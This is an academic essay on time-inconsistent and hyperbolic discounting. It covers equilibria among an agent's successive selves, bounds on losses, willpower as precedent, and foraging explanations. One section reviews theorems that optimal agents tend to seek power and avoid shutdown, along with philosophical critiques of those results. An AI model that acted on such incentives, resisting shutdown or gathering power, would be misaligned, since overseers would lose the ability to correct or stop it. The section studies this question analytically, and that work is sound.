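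Suppose the option to take 3 is deleted from the second step. The first self can then safely continue and get 9, so it gains 1 from the deletion. An agent with stable plans never gains from losing an option, because it can ignore any option it does not want. In this game, having the option to take 3 makes the first self worse off even though no self takes it in equilibrium.

The deletion also helps the second self. While the 3 is available, the first self stops at once and leaves the second with nothing. When the 3 is removed, the second self gets 6. The second self would be better off if it could promise to wait, but the first self has no reason to believe such a promise. So self-binding can benefit both selves. The weights in this example are not hyperbolic, but a hyperbolic agent can face the same problem, as did the agent that accepted 9 on Monday to give up Tuesday's choice.

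An early self can also use its foresight in a way that harms its successors. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study agents that discount exponentially at every moment, but by a factor that changes over time. In one of their examples, an impatient first self with a factor of 0.1 precedes patient selves with a factor of 0.8. The agent has three options:

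- It can collect 4 and stay where it is.
- It can collect 4 and move permanently to a place that pays 3 per step.
- It can go without a reward for one step, collect 10 on the next and return to the start.

The patient selves would repeat the third option forever. The first self puts almost no weight on a reward of 10 that is two steps away, and it knows that if it stays, the next step will bring no reward, so it takes the 4 and moves to the place that gives 3. The move gains it about 0.23 over staying by its own weights, but reduces the value of the future from about 22 to 15 by the next self's weights. A naive first self would have stayed, expecting to collect 4 at every step, and its successors would have been better off.

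He and Zhou argue that nobody can rank naive, sophisticated and self-binding agents from best to worst, because each self judges them by its own standard and there is no common one.

### When the game has no last step

Many agents have no known last step from which to work backwards. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists for any discount weights, under mild conditions. The agent must have a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step, rewards must stay within fixed limits, and the value of what remains must eventually become negligible. They prove this by imposing an end to the game after some number of steps, solving that version backwards, and repeating with later and later endings. Some of these solutions agree over longer and longer stretches of the game, and the rule they converge to is an equilibrium of the endless game.

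There may be more than one equilibrium, and they can have different values. The agent that looked only two steps ahead, and so never collected a reward that rose from 1/2 to 2/3 and beyond, was naive. Lattimore and Hutter show that a sophisticated agent with the same weights has exactly two equilibria, one in which it stops at odd-numbered steps and one in which it stops at even-numbered steps. Each self waits if it expects the next one to stop, because the next reward is larger, and otherwise stops, because it gives no weight to anything later. The first self gets 1/2 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 in the second, while the naive agent gets nothing.

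Lattimore and Hutter think the first self could choose the better equilibrium, since it moves first. This works only if the second self takes the first one's waiting as a sign to stop. If the second self believes that only odd-numbered selves stop, it will wait too. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how the players would settle on one equilibrium "surprisingly understudied" and see it as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

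The agent that kept putting off editing itself faces the same problem even when it foresees what its later selves will do. It loses 10 if it makes the edit today, 8 if it leaves the edit to tomorrow's self, 3 + 3/2 + 10/2 = 9.5 if it leaves it to the self after that, and 11 if it waits three days. Each self will therefore wait up to two days for a later self to act. The agent edits itself today, tomorrow or the day after, depending on which of three equilibria its selves expect.

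These equilibria depend on the date. If the agent must follow the same rule every day, neither always editing nor never editing is an equilibrium. If every self would make the edit, today's self would leave it to tomorrow's, and if no self ever would, today's self would make it. In the only equilibrium with a constant rule, each self makes the edit with probability 3/7. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that an equilibrium without randomness may not exist even when the agent has only finitely many possible states. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter, whose agents can base their choices on the full history, and so on the date.

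Cao and Wang prove that random equilibria exist in a much wider range of problems, including some with infinitely many states and no limit on rewards. They first give the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes an equilibrium easier to find, and then shrink the bonus to zero. They also study a method that computes the equilibrium by repeatedly improving a policy. If the agent discounts steeply enough, the method converges quickly on a single answer for the problem with the bonus. If the agent is more patient, the method can switch back and forth between two policies forever, even when only one equilibrium exists.

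The shape of the discount curve affects these results too. *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2022) studies an agent that decides each period how much to consume and how much to invest. A quasi-hyperbolic agent has an equilibrium even if its investments grow with no randomness. For discount curves in general, guaranteeing an equilibrium requires some randomness in that growth, and counterexamples exist without it. A quasi-hyperbolic agent's selves disagree only about trade-offs between the present and the future, while a hyperbolic agent's selves disagree about trade-offs between any two dates. *Being serious about non-commitment* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2006) finds that changing discount rates can leave the long-run steady state undetermined. So an agent's discount curve may not be enough to predict how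 much wealth it will accumulate, unless other assumptions leave only one equilibrium, as they do in Laibson's model.

Working out an equilibrium can also be too hard for the agent. An agent with one constant discount factor can find its best policy in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. Gan and colleagues show that when the factor changes, even deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action can take time that grows exponentially. They also give a method for finding approximate equilibria, in which no self could gain more than a small amount by changing its action. A real agent may therefore have to settle for roughly predicting what its later selves will do.

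Designers of learning programs have mostly avoided the game between an agent's successive selves. Cao and Wang point out that researchers who study reinforcement learning with hyperbolic discounting mainly look for the plan that is best for the first self, which later selves may not want to keep. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on programs that learn equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

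### How much the conflict can cost

Lattimore and Hutter's bound ties a naive agent's loss to the changes in its weights. If w_k(t) is again the weight that the self at step k gives to a reward at step t, and every reward is between 0 and 1, the loss by the first self's weights is at most

Σ_k Σ_{t>k} |w_k(t) − w_{k+1}(t)|.

The bound shows how much present bias counts as a little. Rescaling a self's weights does not change its choices, so the weights of a quasi-hyperbolic agent can be scaled to match from one self to the next everywhere except at the next self's own step. Adding up these remaining differences gives a maximum loss of

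(1 − β) × δ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.99, the agent can lose at most 0.09 out of a possible 9.91. With β = 0.6, the value Laibson uses in the example with good and bad years, it can lose up to 3.6 out of a possible 6.4. A slight present bias can therefore do only slight harm, whatever choices the agent faces, but the bound doesn't rule out large harm from a strong one.

The same reasoning applies to a program that discounts exponentially but looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. With δ = 0.9, it loses less than 0.06 out of about 9.9 if it searches 50 steps ahead, but could lose more than 2 out of 6.5 if it searches only 10.

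These are worst cases, and in most problems an agent will lose far less. But no general bound could be much tighter. Lattimore and Hutter construct a game in which each self ignores the current step and moves on for a slightly better reward at the next one. The agent ends up with almost nothing, a loss very close to the maximum the bound allows.

### Lapses as precedents

The psychologist George Ainslie argues that successive selves can cooperate even when none of them can bind the others. A person treats today's choice as a precedent. If they give in to temptation today, they expect to give in next time, and this expectation makes it harder to resist. Willpower, in this account, is a kind of bargain among these selves, and each self keeps to it because a lapse would put the rest of the bargain at risk.

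Suppose an agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t), and every week it chooses between 16 now and 30 a day later. If it considers only today's choice, it prefers the 16, because tomorrow's 30 is worth only 15 to it now. If taking the 16 today also means taking it next week, the agent has to compare two series of rewards.

| | This week | Next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in both times | 16 | 16/8 = 2 | 18 |
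| Wait both times | 30/2 = 15 | 30/9 = 3.33 | 18.33 |

The agent now prefers to wait. Grouping the choices would not change an exponential agent's preference, because it ranks the two rewards in the same order every week.

The agent would rather give in today and start waiting next week, which would be worth 19.33. It holds back because next week's self would see the lapse, expect later selves to give in too, and so have no reason to wait. The game between the selves has one equilibrium in which every self waits as long as no earlier self has given in, and another in which every self always gives in. The agent's past behaviour determines which one its selves expect.

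For this to work without outside enforcement, the choices must keep coming, with no foreseeable last one. A self facing the last choice would have no future cooperation to protect, so it would take the 16. The self before it would foresee this and do the same, and cooperation would unravel in the same way as Laibson's savings contracts.

The agent must also care enough about the future choices at stake. If the choice came up every 30 days instead of every week, the agent would wait only if today's decision affected at least six later ones. It must expect to remember its lapses, too. If only next week's choice were at stake, the agent would wait only if it thought there was more than a 75 per cent chance that next week's self would remember a lapse and follow the precedent.

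Even a lapse that the agent remembers does not weaken the bargain if later selves can excuse it. A dieter who eats cake at a wedding may decide that weddings don't count. If later selves accept the excuse, the dieter gets the cake without breaking the bargain, but an agent who can always find such an excuse has no bargain left. The opposite mistake is to allow no exceptions for fear that any exception will count as a lapse. A rule adopted to resist temptation can then turn into compulsive work or miserliness.

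A program with a complete record of its actions would remember its lapses better than a person does. But if it could also predict its later choices directly from its code, it would learn nothing new about itself from a lapse. It would still have a reason to wait if its later selves were set to respond to the record, but not if they judged each choice separately.

Ainslie accepts that this theory makes behaviour harder to predict from incentives alone. Two agents with the same discount curve and opportunities may behave differently, one waiting every week and the other always giving in, because one of them once lapsed.

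## The view that patience matters more than the shape of the curve

An agent can disagree with its later selves and still want power as much as an agent that keeps all its plans. What matters, in this view, is the total weight it gives to the periods in which the power would pay off. Suppose an agent can pay c today to receive one extra unit of reward in every period from a to b. By its present weights, it should pay exactly when

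D(a) + D(a+1) + … + D(b) > c.

An exponential agent and a hyperbolic agent that put the same total weight on those periods would therefore pay the same price.

### Power as average success

The main formal support for this view is *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) and their more general 2021 version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each one and discounts future rewards exponentially by a factor γ. "Farsighted" means that γ is close to 1. The model fixes which moves are possible but draws the rewards at random, to represent ignorance about what the agent wants.

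An agent's power in a state s is how well it could do from there, averaged over all the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward the agent gets by acting optimally, and R(s) is the reward in its current state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, so power does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

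One of their examples is a small graph. From a junction, the agent can go left into one room, right into another, or into a shutdown state that it can never leave. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent cannot stay in the upper one and must return to the lower one. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's power is as follows.

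| Position | Power | At γ = 0.5 | As γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower state of the left-hand room | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Either state of the right-hand room | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

After shutdown the agent has only one possible future, and a single random reward averages 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two states, and the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, an agent that prefers the upper state can be there only every other step. This hardly matters to a very impatient agent, which looks only one step ahead, but a patient agent takes every forced return into account.

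Patience can also change which of two positions is more powerful. Turner and colleagues compare two positions. In the first, the agent can move at once to either of two permanent states. In the second, it must wait a step and can then choose among three. The best of two random rewards averages 2/3, which is the first position's power. The best of three averages 3/4, so the second position's power is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is more than 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3. If the wait lasts n steps, the condition becomes γ^n > 2/3, so γ must be above 0.96 for a ten-step wait and above 0.996 for a hundred-step wait.

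For an exponential agent, γ^n is the share of its future weight that lies beyond the wait. The same calculation therefore works for other curves, and the position with three options is more powerful if that share is more than two thirds. For a quasi-hyperbolic agent, β cancels out because it reduces every future step by the same proportion. This kind of present bias doesn't change the agent's power, only what the agent will give up now to get that power. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 has enough weight beyond a ten-step wait only if it expects to last at least about 650 steps. The shape of the curve therefore affects this measure by changing how the agent's weight is spread over the future.

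### Every discount factor, or only γ = 1

Power measures what an agent could do, so it takes a further argument to show that agents with most goals would choose it. Turner and colleagues prove some results of this kind for every γ between 0 and 1, but only for environments with exact symmetries. In the small graph, each path through the left-hand room has a counterpart through the right-hand room that visits the matching states at the same steps. The right-hand room also allows one path with no counterpart, in which the agent stays in the upper state. If an assignment of rewards makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards of matching states makes it best to go right. At least as many assignments therefore favour going right as going left.

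Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by taking any assignment of rewards to states, considering all the ways of redistributing the same rewards among the states, and counting how many favour each action. The argument pairs up visits to states that happen at the same time, so it should work with any discount weights as long as the agent keeps to its plan. An agent whose preferences change along the way is a harder case.

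Few environments contain exact copies of their own parts, so Turner and colleagues also prove results that apply more widely. These results set the discount factor γ to 1, which they interpret as maximising average reward per step over an endless future. Only the states the agent ends up visiting forever then affect its score. Shutdown is one such outcome, and the rest of the environment usually offers many others, so the agent avoids shutdown under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leaves the player on one "game over" screen and rules out thousands of other endings.

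The 2019 version gives a figure for this in a grid from a standard AI textbook, where the agent can stay forever in any of 11 states. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, a sufficiently patient agent avoids a given state under 10/11 of the possible rewards. If that state is shutdown, the same proportion of agents would act to prevent it, however complicated the necessary steps. These results apply to where the agent ends up, not to the states it passes through on the way. A robot may pause in the middle of a room, for example, but for most goals it will not stay there.

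Real agents usually discount at least a little, so the results for γ = 1 need to extend to slightly lower values. Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more power than another at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. In the example with the one-step wait, the two positions have power 3/4 and 2/3 at γ = 1, and the gap closes only when γ falls to 2/3. With a hundred-step wait, it closes at 0.996, so γ may have to be very close to 1 for the result to hold.

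Continuity extends the measure of power from γ = 1 to values just below it, but does not extend the claim about what agents choose. The 2021 version leaves open whether most goals still favour the same actions just below γ = 1. The 2019 version proves a result of this kind, but assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution.

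Under the same assumptions, the 2019 version links power seeking directly to patience. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward, and no action is best for more goals than any other. An environment can make one action best for more goals than another only if the chance that a given path is best varies with γ. The effect need not always go in the same direction, since two paths can swap places in an agent's ranking more than once as γ rises, although Turner and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often.

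The results for γ = 1 are also relevant to agents that do not discount exponentially. Hutter considers agents that weight rewards by fixed date, using any weights that never rise over time and have a finite sum. He compares the average reward over an agent's whole life with the discounted value of its remaining rewards, judged from later and later dates. If both converge, their limits are equal. An agent whose horizon grows with age, such as one that has rewritten itself with a power-law curve, should therefore increasingly choose like an agent that maximises average reward.

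A patient exponential agent may never come to value the future at its average reward, because its horizon stays the same length. Hutter gives the example of one good step, then two bad ones, three good ones, four bad ones and so on, where a good step gives a reward of 1 and a bad one gives 0. The average reward approaches 1/2, and so does the value of the future to an agent that weights the reward at step k by 1/(k(k+1)). For an exponential agent, however high its γ, that value keeps swinging between nearly 1 at the start of a long good run and nearly 0 at the start of a long bad one.

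### Comparing curves of different shapes

To test whether shape matters apart from patience, one would compare agents that are equally patient but have different curves. Such curves cannot agree at every delay, as Rasmusen's table showed, so the comparison depends on how one defines equal patience.

Suppose an agent can acquire a resource that will bring it one unit in every period from 10 to 100. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values this resource at 1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/101, which is about 2.27. An exponential agent values it at (δ^10 − δ^101)/(1 − δ), which depends heavily on δ.

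| What the exponential curve shares with the hyperbola | δ | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at a delay of 1 period | 0.500 | 0.002 |
| Weight at a delay of 10 periods | 0.787 | 0.43 |
| Total weight on periods 0 to 100 | 0.808 | 0.61 |
| Weight at a delay of 100 periods | 0.955 | 13.8 |

If the curves match at one period, the hyperbolic agent would pay over a thousand times as much for the resource as the exponential agent. If they match at 100 periods, the exponential agent would pay six times as much as the hyperbolic one. Which agent seems more eager for power therefore depends on where the curves match, and neither match is more correct.

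How much an agent values a kind of power depends on the weight it gives to the periods in which that power will be useful. Even when both agents have the same total weight, the hyperbolic agent would value this resource nearly four times as highly as the exponential agent would. If the resource were useful in periods 1 to 9 instead, the exponential agent would value it at 3.58 and the hyperbolic agent at only 1.93.

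An exponential agent with δ of about 0.879 initially values the original resource at 2.27, as the hyperbolic agent does. Nine periods later, when the first payment is one period away, the exponential agent values it at 7.3 and the hyperbolic agent, if its discount weights slide forward with time, values it at 4.1. For any single investment on any date, some exponential agent will pay the same as a given hyperbolic one. The claim that only patience matters is therefore easy to defend for any one decision, but doubtful when one measure of patience has to predict an agent's choices at several dates.

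### Weights with an infinite sum

Exponential and hyperbolic curves still differ in one way, however one matches them. The weights of an exponential curve add up to 1/(1 − δ), so some permanent gains are too small or too distant to justify a given sacrifice. The weights of a plain hyperbola have an infinite sum, so a hyperbolic agent would accept any finite sacrifice for a permanent gain, even a tiny one that begins a million years from now. This appears to make the hyperbolic agent the more extreme power seeker.

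However, the sum grows extremely slowly. With k = 1, a gain of one unit per period from period 10 onwards makes up for a loss of 10 units only after about 231,000 periods, and for a loss of 20 only after about five billion. Each further unit of loss multiplies the time needed by about 2.7. Any constant risk that the rewards will stop also makes the sum finite. If the risk is 1 per cent per period, the weights add up to less than 5, and if it is one in a million, they add up to less than 14. The agent would make unlimited sacrifices only if it expected its gains to last practically forever.

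Uncertainty about the size of the risk can make the expected value of the future infinite again for an agent that does not discount, but not for a hyperbolic agent. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes that if a constant risk could be arbitrarily low, the expected length of the future can be infinite. When every risk up to some maximum is equally likely, the chance of surviving t periods falls roughly as 1/t. A hyperbolic agent multiplies this chance by weights that also fall as 1/t, so the products have a finite sum.

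If the future is endless, the agent needs a way to compare infinite totals. The *overtaking criterion* prefers one stream of rewards to another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This ranks a permanent income of two pence a year above one of a penny, but it cannot rank two streams whose running totals keep overtaking each other. Ord instead gives each stream a value in the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. Without discounting, an income of one unit per period is worth ω, an infinite number. Under a hyperbolic curve, the same income is worth roughly the logarithm of ω, which is still infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. In both cases, doubling the income doubles its value.

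These methods rank the agent's options, but there may still be no best one. Suppose that at each step an agent can either keep building up its capacity, which earns no reward, or stop and use that capacity to earn rewards. If it stops at step k, it receives k/(k+1) at that step and every later one. If it waits one more step, it gives up k/(k+1) once and receives 1/((k+1)(k+2)) more at every later step.

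An exponential agent with δ = 0.9 gives all later steps together nine times the weight of the current one. At step 2, it would lose 2/3 by waiting and gain 9/12, so it waits. At step 3, it would lose 3/4 and gain only 9/20, so it stops. A hyperbolic agent gives all later steps together infinite weight, so even a small addition to its income outweighs the loss from waiting, and every later stopping date is better than every earlier one. If it always acts on this comparison, it gathers power forever and never uses it.

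Hutter finds that an agent that does not discount can fail in the same way when it can claim a slowly rising reward only once. It waits until the last step of its life to claim the reward, so if its life has no last step, it never does. Turner and colleagues can safely set γ to 1 because their environments have finitely many states, so an agent cannot keep improving its position forever.

Researchers usually rule out infinite sums by assumption, as Hutter does. *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its results only to weights that shrink faster than a geometric sequence, which excludes even power-law curves with finite sums. So there are few theorems about how an agent with a plain hyperbolic discount curve would behave over an endless future.

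### From theorems to predictions

Two philosophers have examined what theorems about power imply for AI systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predicting catastrophe takes much more than showing that power is useful for most goals. The prediction also requires that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue so much power that their success would permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. But agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. For example, Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank to get it.

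Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that patient agents tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown matters mainly if the agent already wants something terrible, and that the theorems give no reason to expect that it will. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean just a good position from which to pursue one's goals, so an agent that wants to save whales will seek it too.

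Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group would accept any pizza topping that someone else suggested, each of them has complete power over the order. But Tarsney adds that when agents want different things and will not give way, more power for one probably means less for the others. That answers part of Thorstad's objection, because an agent could then threaten people's control without aiming to.

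Thorstad's second objection is to how the theorems count options. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless, pointless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most goals favour entering it. If this conclusion is right, Dreamland offers an easy way to make AI systems harmless. One could reject it on the grounds that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then one can no longer rely on counting states to show that agents avoid shutdown.

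A defender could reply that states should count separately only if plausible goals distinguish between them. Most goals people give to machines concern the outside world, so all of Dreamland would count as roughly one option. This reply seems right, but it relies on an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorems were meant to hold without one.

Thorstad also doubts that redistributing an agent's rewards reveals anything about the agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3, each state in the left-hand room at 2 and each state in the right-hand room at 1 will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of these numbers would change what it does, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if its training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who helps an old lady across the street and could not easily have become someone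 who prefers to rob her, however many crimes are possible. As evidence that AI systems can learn such values, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave moral reasons.

One reply in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) is that a system may know what people want without acting on it, so a good answer to a question about tumours is weak evidence of what the system would do. Another is a theorem about training and other ways of producing decisions. If designers can redirect such a process towards many different targets by changing its settings, then most settings lead to power seeking, even when the resulting agent does not act optimally, and the proportion grows with the amount of power at stake. The theorem counts settings of the process that produces an agent's values instead of counting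 the values themselves, which is closer to what Thorstad asks for. But it still gives every setting equal weight, although designers choose theirs with care.

Tarsney tries to state what is right about the theorems without assuming discounted rewards. In this model, the agent works through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Its goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A situation gives the agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider".

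| The more powerful situation offers | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| All the other's lotteries and some more | Is more likely to choose it than the other |
| All the other's lotteries, with room to spare in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some more | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely to choose it than the other |

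These comparisons cover survival, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. But they leave many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair and still predict which one agents with random goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. Which situation gives more power depends on what the agent wants. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first, where it can be sure of avoiding it. An agent that likes only one does better in the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

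Discounting can also make power hard to rank, because the choice between two options now and three later depends on γ. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their goals will not change, which is not true of a sophisticated agent with sliding weights.

Tarsney thinks the theorems predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal has reason to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. Tarsney expects the theorems to predict much less in a world where no one can gain that much power and trying to is risky.

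Even near-absolute power may not attract an agent that has to wait for it. Suppose an agent has no choices for 100 steps and can then get a reward close to the maximum of 1 at every later step. By Turner and colleagues' measure, an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 has a power of about 0.50001 at the start, hardly more than if it had been shut down. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 that expects to last 10,000 steps has a power of about 0.76, although it discounts the first step much more steeply. An exponential agent would need a γ above 0.99 to match it.

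## The view that hyperbolic choice comes from uncertainty or foraging rules

An agent can make hyperbolic choices even if it cares about every date equally. It may doubt that a later reward will arrive, or want to collect as much food as it can in the time it has. Or it may judge near rewards more accurately than distant ones. Under simple assumptions, each explanation leads to the curve 1/(1+kt). They differ in whether the agent will change its mind as a reward gets closer and whether it would give up some reward to bind itself.

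### An unknown risk of loss

A delayed reward may be lost before it arrives, as when rivals raid an animal's food store or a borrower defaults on a loan. The *hazard rate* λ is the chance of such a loss per unit of time. If λ is constant and known, a reward t periods away survives with probability e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting.

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered an agent that does not know λ. It has to average the chance of survival over all the hazard rates it thinks possible. If f(λ) describes its beliefs, then, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, it discounts hyperbolically when

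∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt).

An exponential distribution with mean k, f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), meets this condition:

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

The average falls more and more slowly because high hazard rates matter less at long delays. A reward that has lasted 50 periods was probably never in much danger, so it is likely to last one more. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that this explanation leaves out any dislike of waiting.

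Now suppose that m periods pass and the reward is still there. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its belief in each λ by e^(−λm), the probability that the reward would last that long. The result is another exponential distribution, with a lower mean of k/(1+km). A reward t periods further ahead now has weight

1/(1 + kt/(1+km)) = (1+km)/(1+k(m+t)).

With k = 1, this is the formula for an agent that rewrote itself in year 0 and tied its hyperbolic discounting to calendar dates. The new weights are the original ones multiplied by 1 + km, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for stable plans.

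In the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, with k = 1 per day, the doubtful agent values the rewards at 8 and 10 on Monday, as the hyperbolic agent did. On Tuesday, if both rewards are still available, its expected hazard rate has dropped to 1/2, so the 30 has weight 2/3 and is worth 20. The agent waits, whereas the hyperbolic agent with sliding weights took the 16.

The agent that doubts whether rewards will last adjusts its patience to the evidence, so it becomes less patient when it sees similar rewards disappear. The rewritten agent weights rewards only by their date, so it ignores such losses unless it estimates the risk separately.

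Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a more general result. An agent whose pure time preference is exponential and who updates its beliefs correctly will keep its plans, however the hazard rate varies over time. It will seem more patient about distant delays than near ones if and only if it expects the hazard rate to fall. In one of Halevy's examples, a fraction r of promises are never kept and the rest always are. A reward available now has weight 1, and a reward promised in t periods has weight (1−r)δ^t. This is the quasi-hyperbolic formula with β = 1 − r, so a person who thinks 40 per cent of promises are worthless looks the same as one with a β of 0.6. Once the promise proves good, the person who doubted it has no reason to change plans.

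The risk of death is a less convincing source of the curve, because it rises with age in adults. Halevy shows that a person's expected risk can still fall if surviving leads them to conclude that they are less frail than they feared. If their initial belief about their frailty is an exponential distribution, this happens only if the yearly risk they first expect is higher than the rate at which ageing increases it. Adult death rates rise by about 9 per cent a year, doubling about every eight years, so the person would have to start by expecting a yearly risk of death above 9 per cent. Beliefs that allow for a few very frail people could relax this condition, but doubt about promises seems a more likely explanation for everyday choices.

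### When doubt can reverse a choice

Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" both for an agent that makes different choices when given two separate offers and for one that changes its mind about the same offer as time passes. Sozou's model explains only the first pattern. Suppose each offer comes from a different stranger, whose reliability the agent must guess afresh. The agent takes 16 today over 30 tomorrow from one stranger, but prefers 30 in two days to 16 tomorrow from another. Both choices maximise its expected reward, and it has not broken any plan.

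Within a single offer, the agent changes its mind only if it is surprised or fails to learn from the reward's survival, as an animal following a fixed rule might. Suppose that on Tuesday a new stranger unexpectedly takes over the promise. The agent's expected hazard rate returns to 1, so the 30 is worth 15 and the agent takes the 16. If it had known on Monday that this would happen, it would have given Wednesday's reward a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The 30 would then have been worth 7.5 and the 16 worth 8, so the agent would have planned to take the 16 all along.

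Fawcett, McNamara and Houston, in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, reply that Dasgupta and Maskin's criticism depends on what the animal can observe. An animal that cannot tell whether the rewards are still there learns nothing by waiting and should keep to its original choice. This too is a reason for stable preferences, so it does not help Sozou's model explain reversals over time.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may eat the fruit first. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and will probably ripen on day 5, while the blackberries are worth 14 and will probably ripen on day 10. The crows' hazard rate is 0.1 per day. Judged from day 0, each bush has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its likely date.

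| Time, if neither bush has ripened | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Just before day 5 | 10 | 9.3 |

The bird starts at the blackberry bush and switches shortly before day 3. At first, the blackberries could ripen early on any of ten days. Each day without ripe fruit removes one of these chances, and the loss is greater for the more valuable crop. The bird gains by changing its mind, so it would not want anyone to stop it.

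A bird cannot know the true chance of early ripening, so Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that it evolved an urge to switch that works well on average. The urge leads to bad choices when the rewards always come on time. The bird can discover this only through repeated experience, and may then learn to remove the option to switch.

### Food per unit of time

An animal that makes the same choice over and over does best by maximising the food it collects per unit of time. Suppose each round consists of a delay D followed by a fixed time τ for handling the food and getting ready for the next round. An option that provides an amount A then brings in food at a rate of

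A/(τ + D) = (A/τ) × 1/(1 + D/τ).

Since τ is the same for every option, the animal ranks them exactly as a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/τ would. If τ is one minute, the rewards of 16 and 30 give the following amounts.

| Option | Rounds per hour | Food per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 at once | 60 | 960 |
| 30 after 1 minute | 30 | 900 |
| 16 after 1 minute | 30 | 480 |
| 30 after 2 minutes | 20 | 600 |

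The animal should take the smaller reward when it is immediate and wait for the larger one when both are a minute further off. It values food equally at the start and end of the hour, but each minute of waiting leaves it less time for other rounds.

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, derive the same curve for an agent that finds no other rewards between its choices. Here τ is the average time the agent spends on everything else before the choice recurs. The curve's steepness therefore reflects the agent's surroundings and may change with them. If the agent also finds rewards elsewhere, it gives up more by waiting, and a delay removes a larger fraction of a small reward's value than of a large one's.

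An animal that maximises its food per hour need not change its mind partway through a round. Suppose it has already waited one minute and can get 16 units of food after one more minute or 30 after two more. If it switches to the 16 in every round, it gets 480 units an hour instead of 600. It would switch only if it ignored the minute it had already waited and compared 16/1 with 30/2. Fawcett and colleagues argue that switching can be the best policy when the choice repeats forever and the animal knows that both rewards are still available. This seems to hold only if future rounds also start with the shorter delays, because otherwise every round still includes the first minute.

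The argument also depends on the animal facing the choice repeatedly. Fawcett and colleagues show that an animal facing it only once, with a constant risk of losing the reward and no other way to feed, should discount exponentially. If waiting keeps the animal from feeding elsewhere, adding the same delay to both options can make it switch from the larger reward to the smaller one, the opposite of the hyperbolic pattern. This happens because neither reward is worth the wait once the delays are long enough, and choosing the sooner one lets the animal leave to feed elsewhere earlier.

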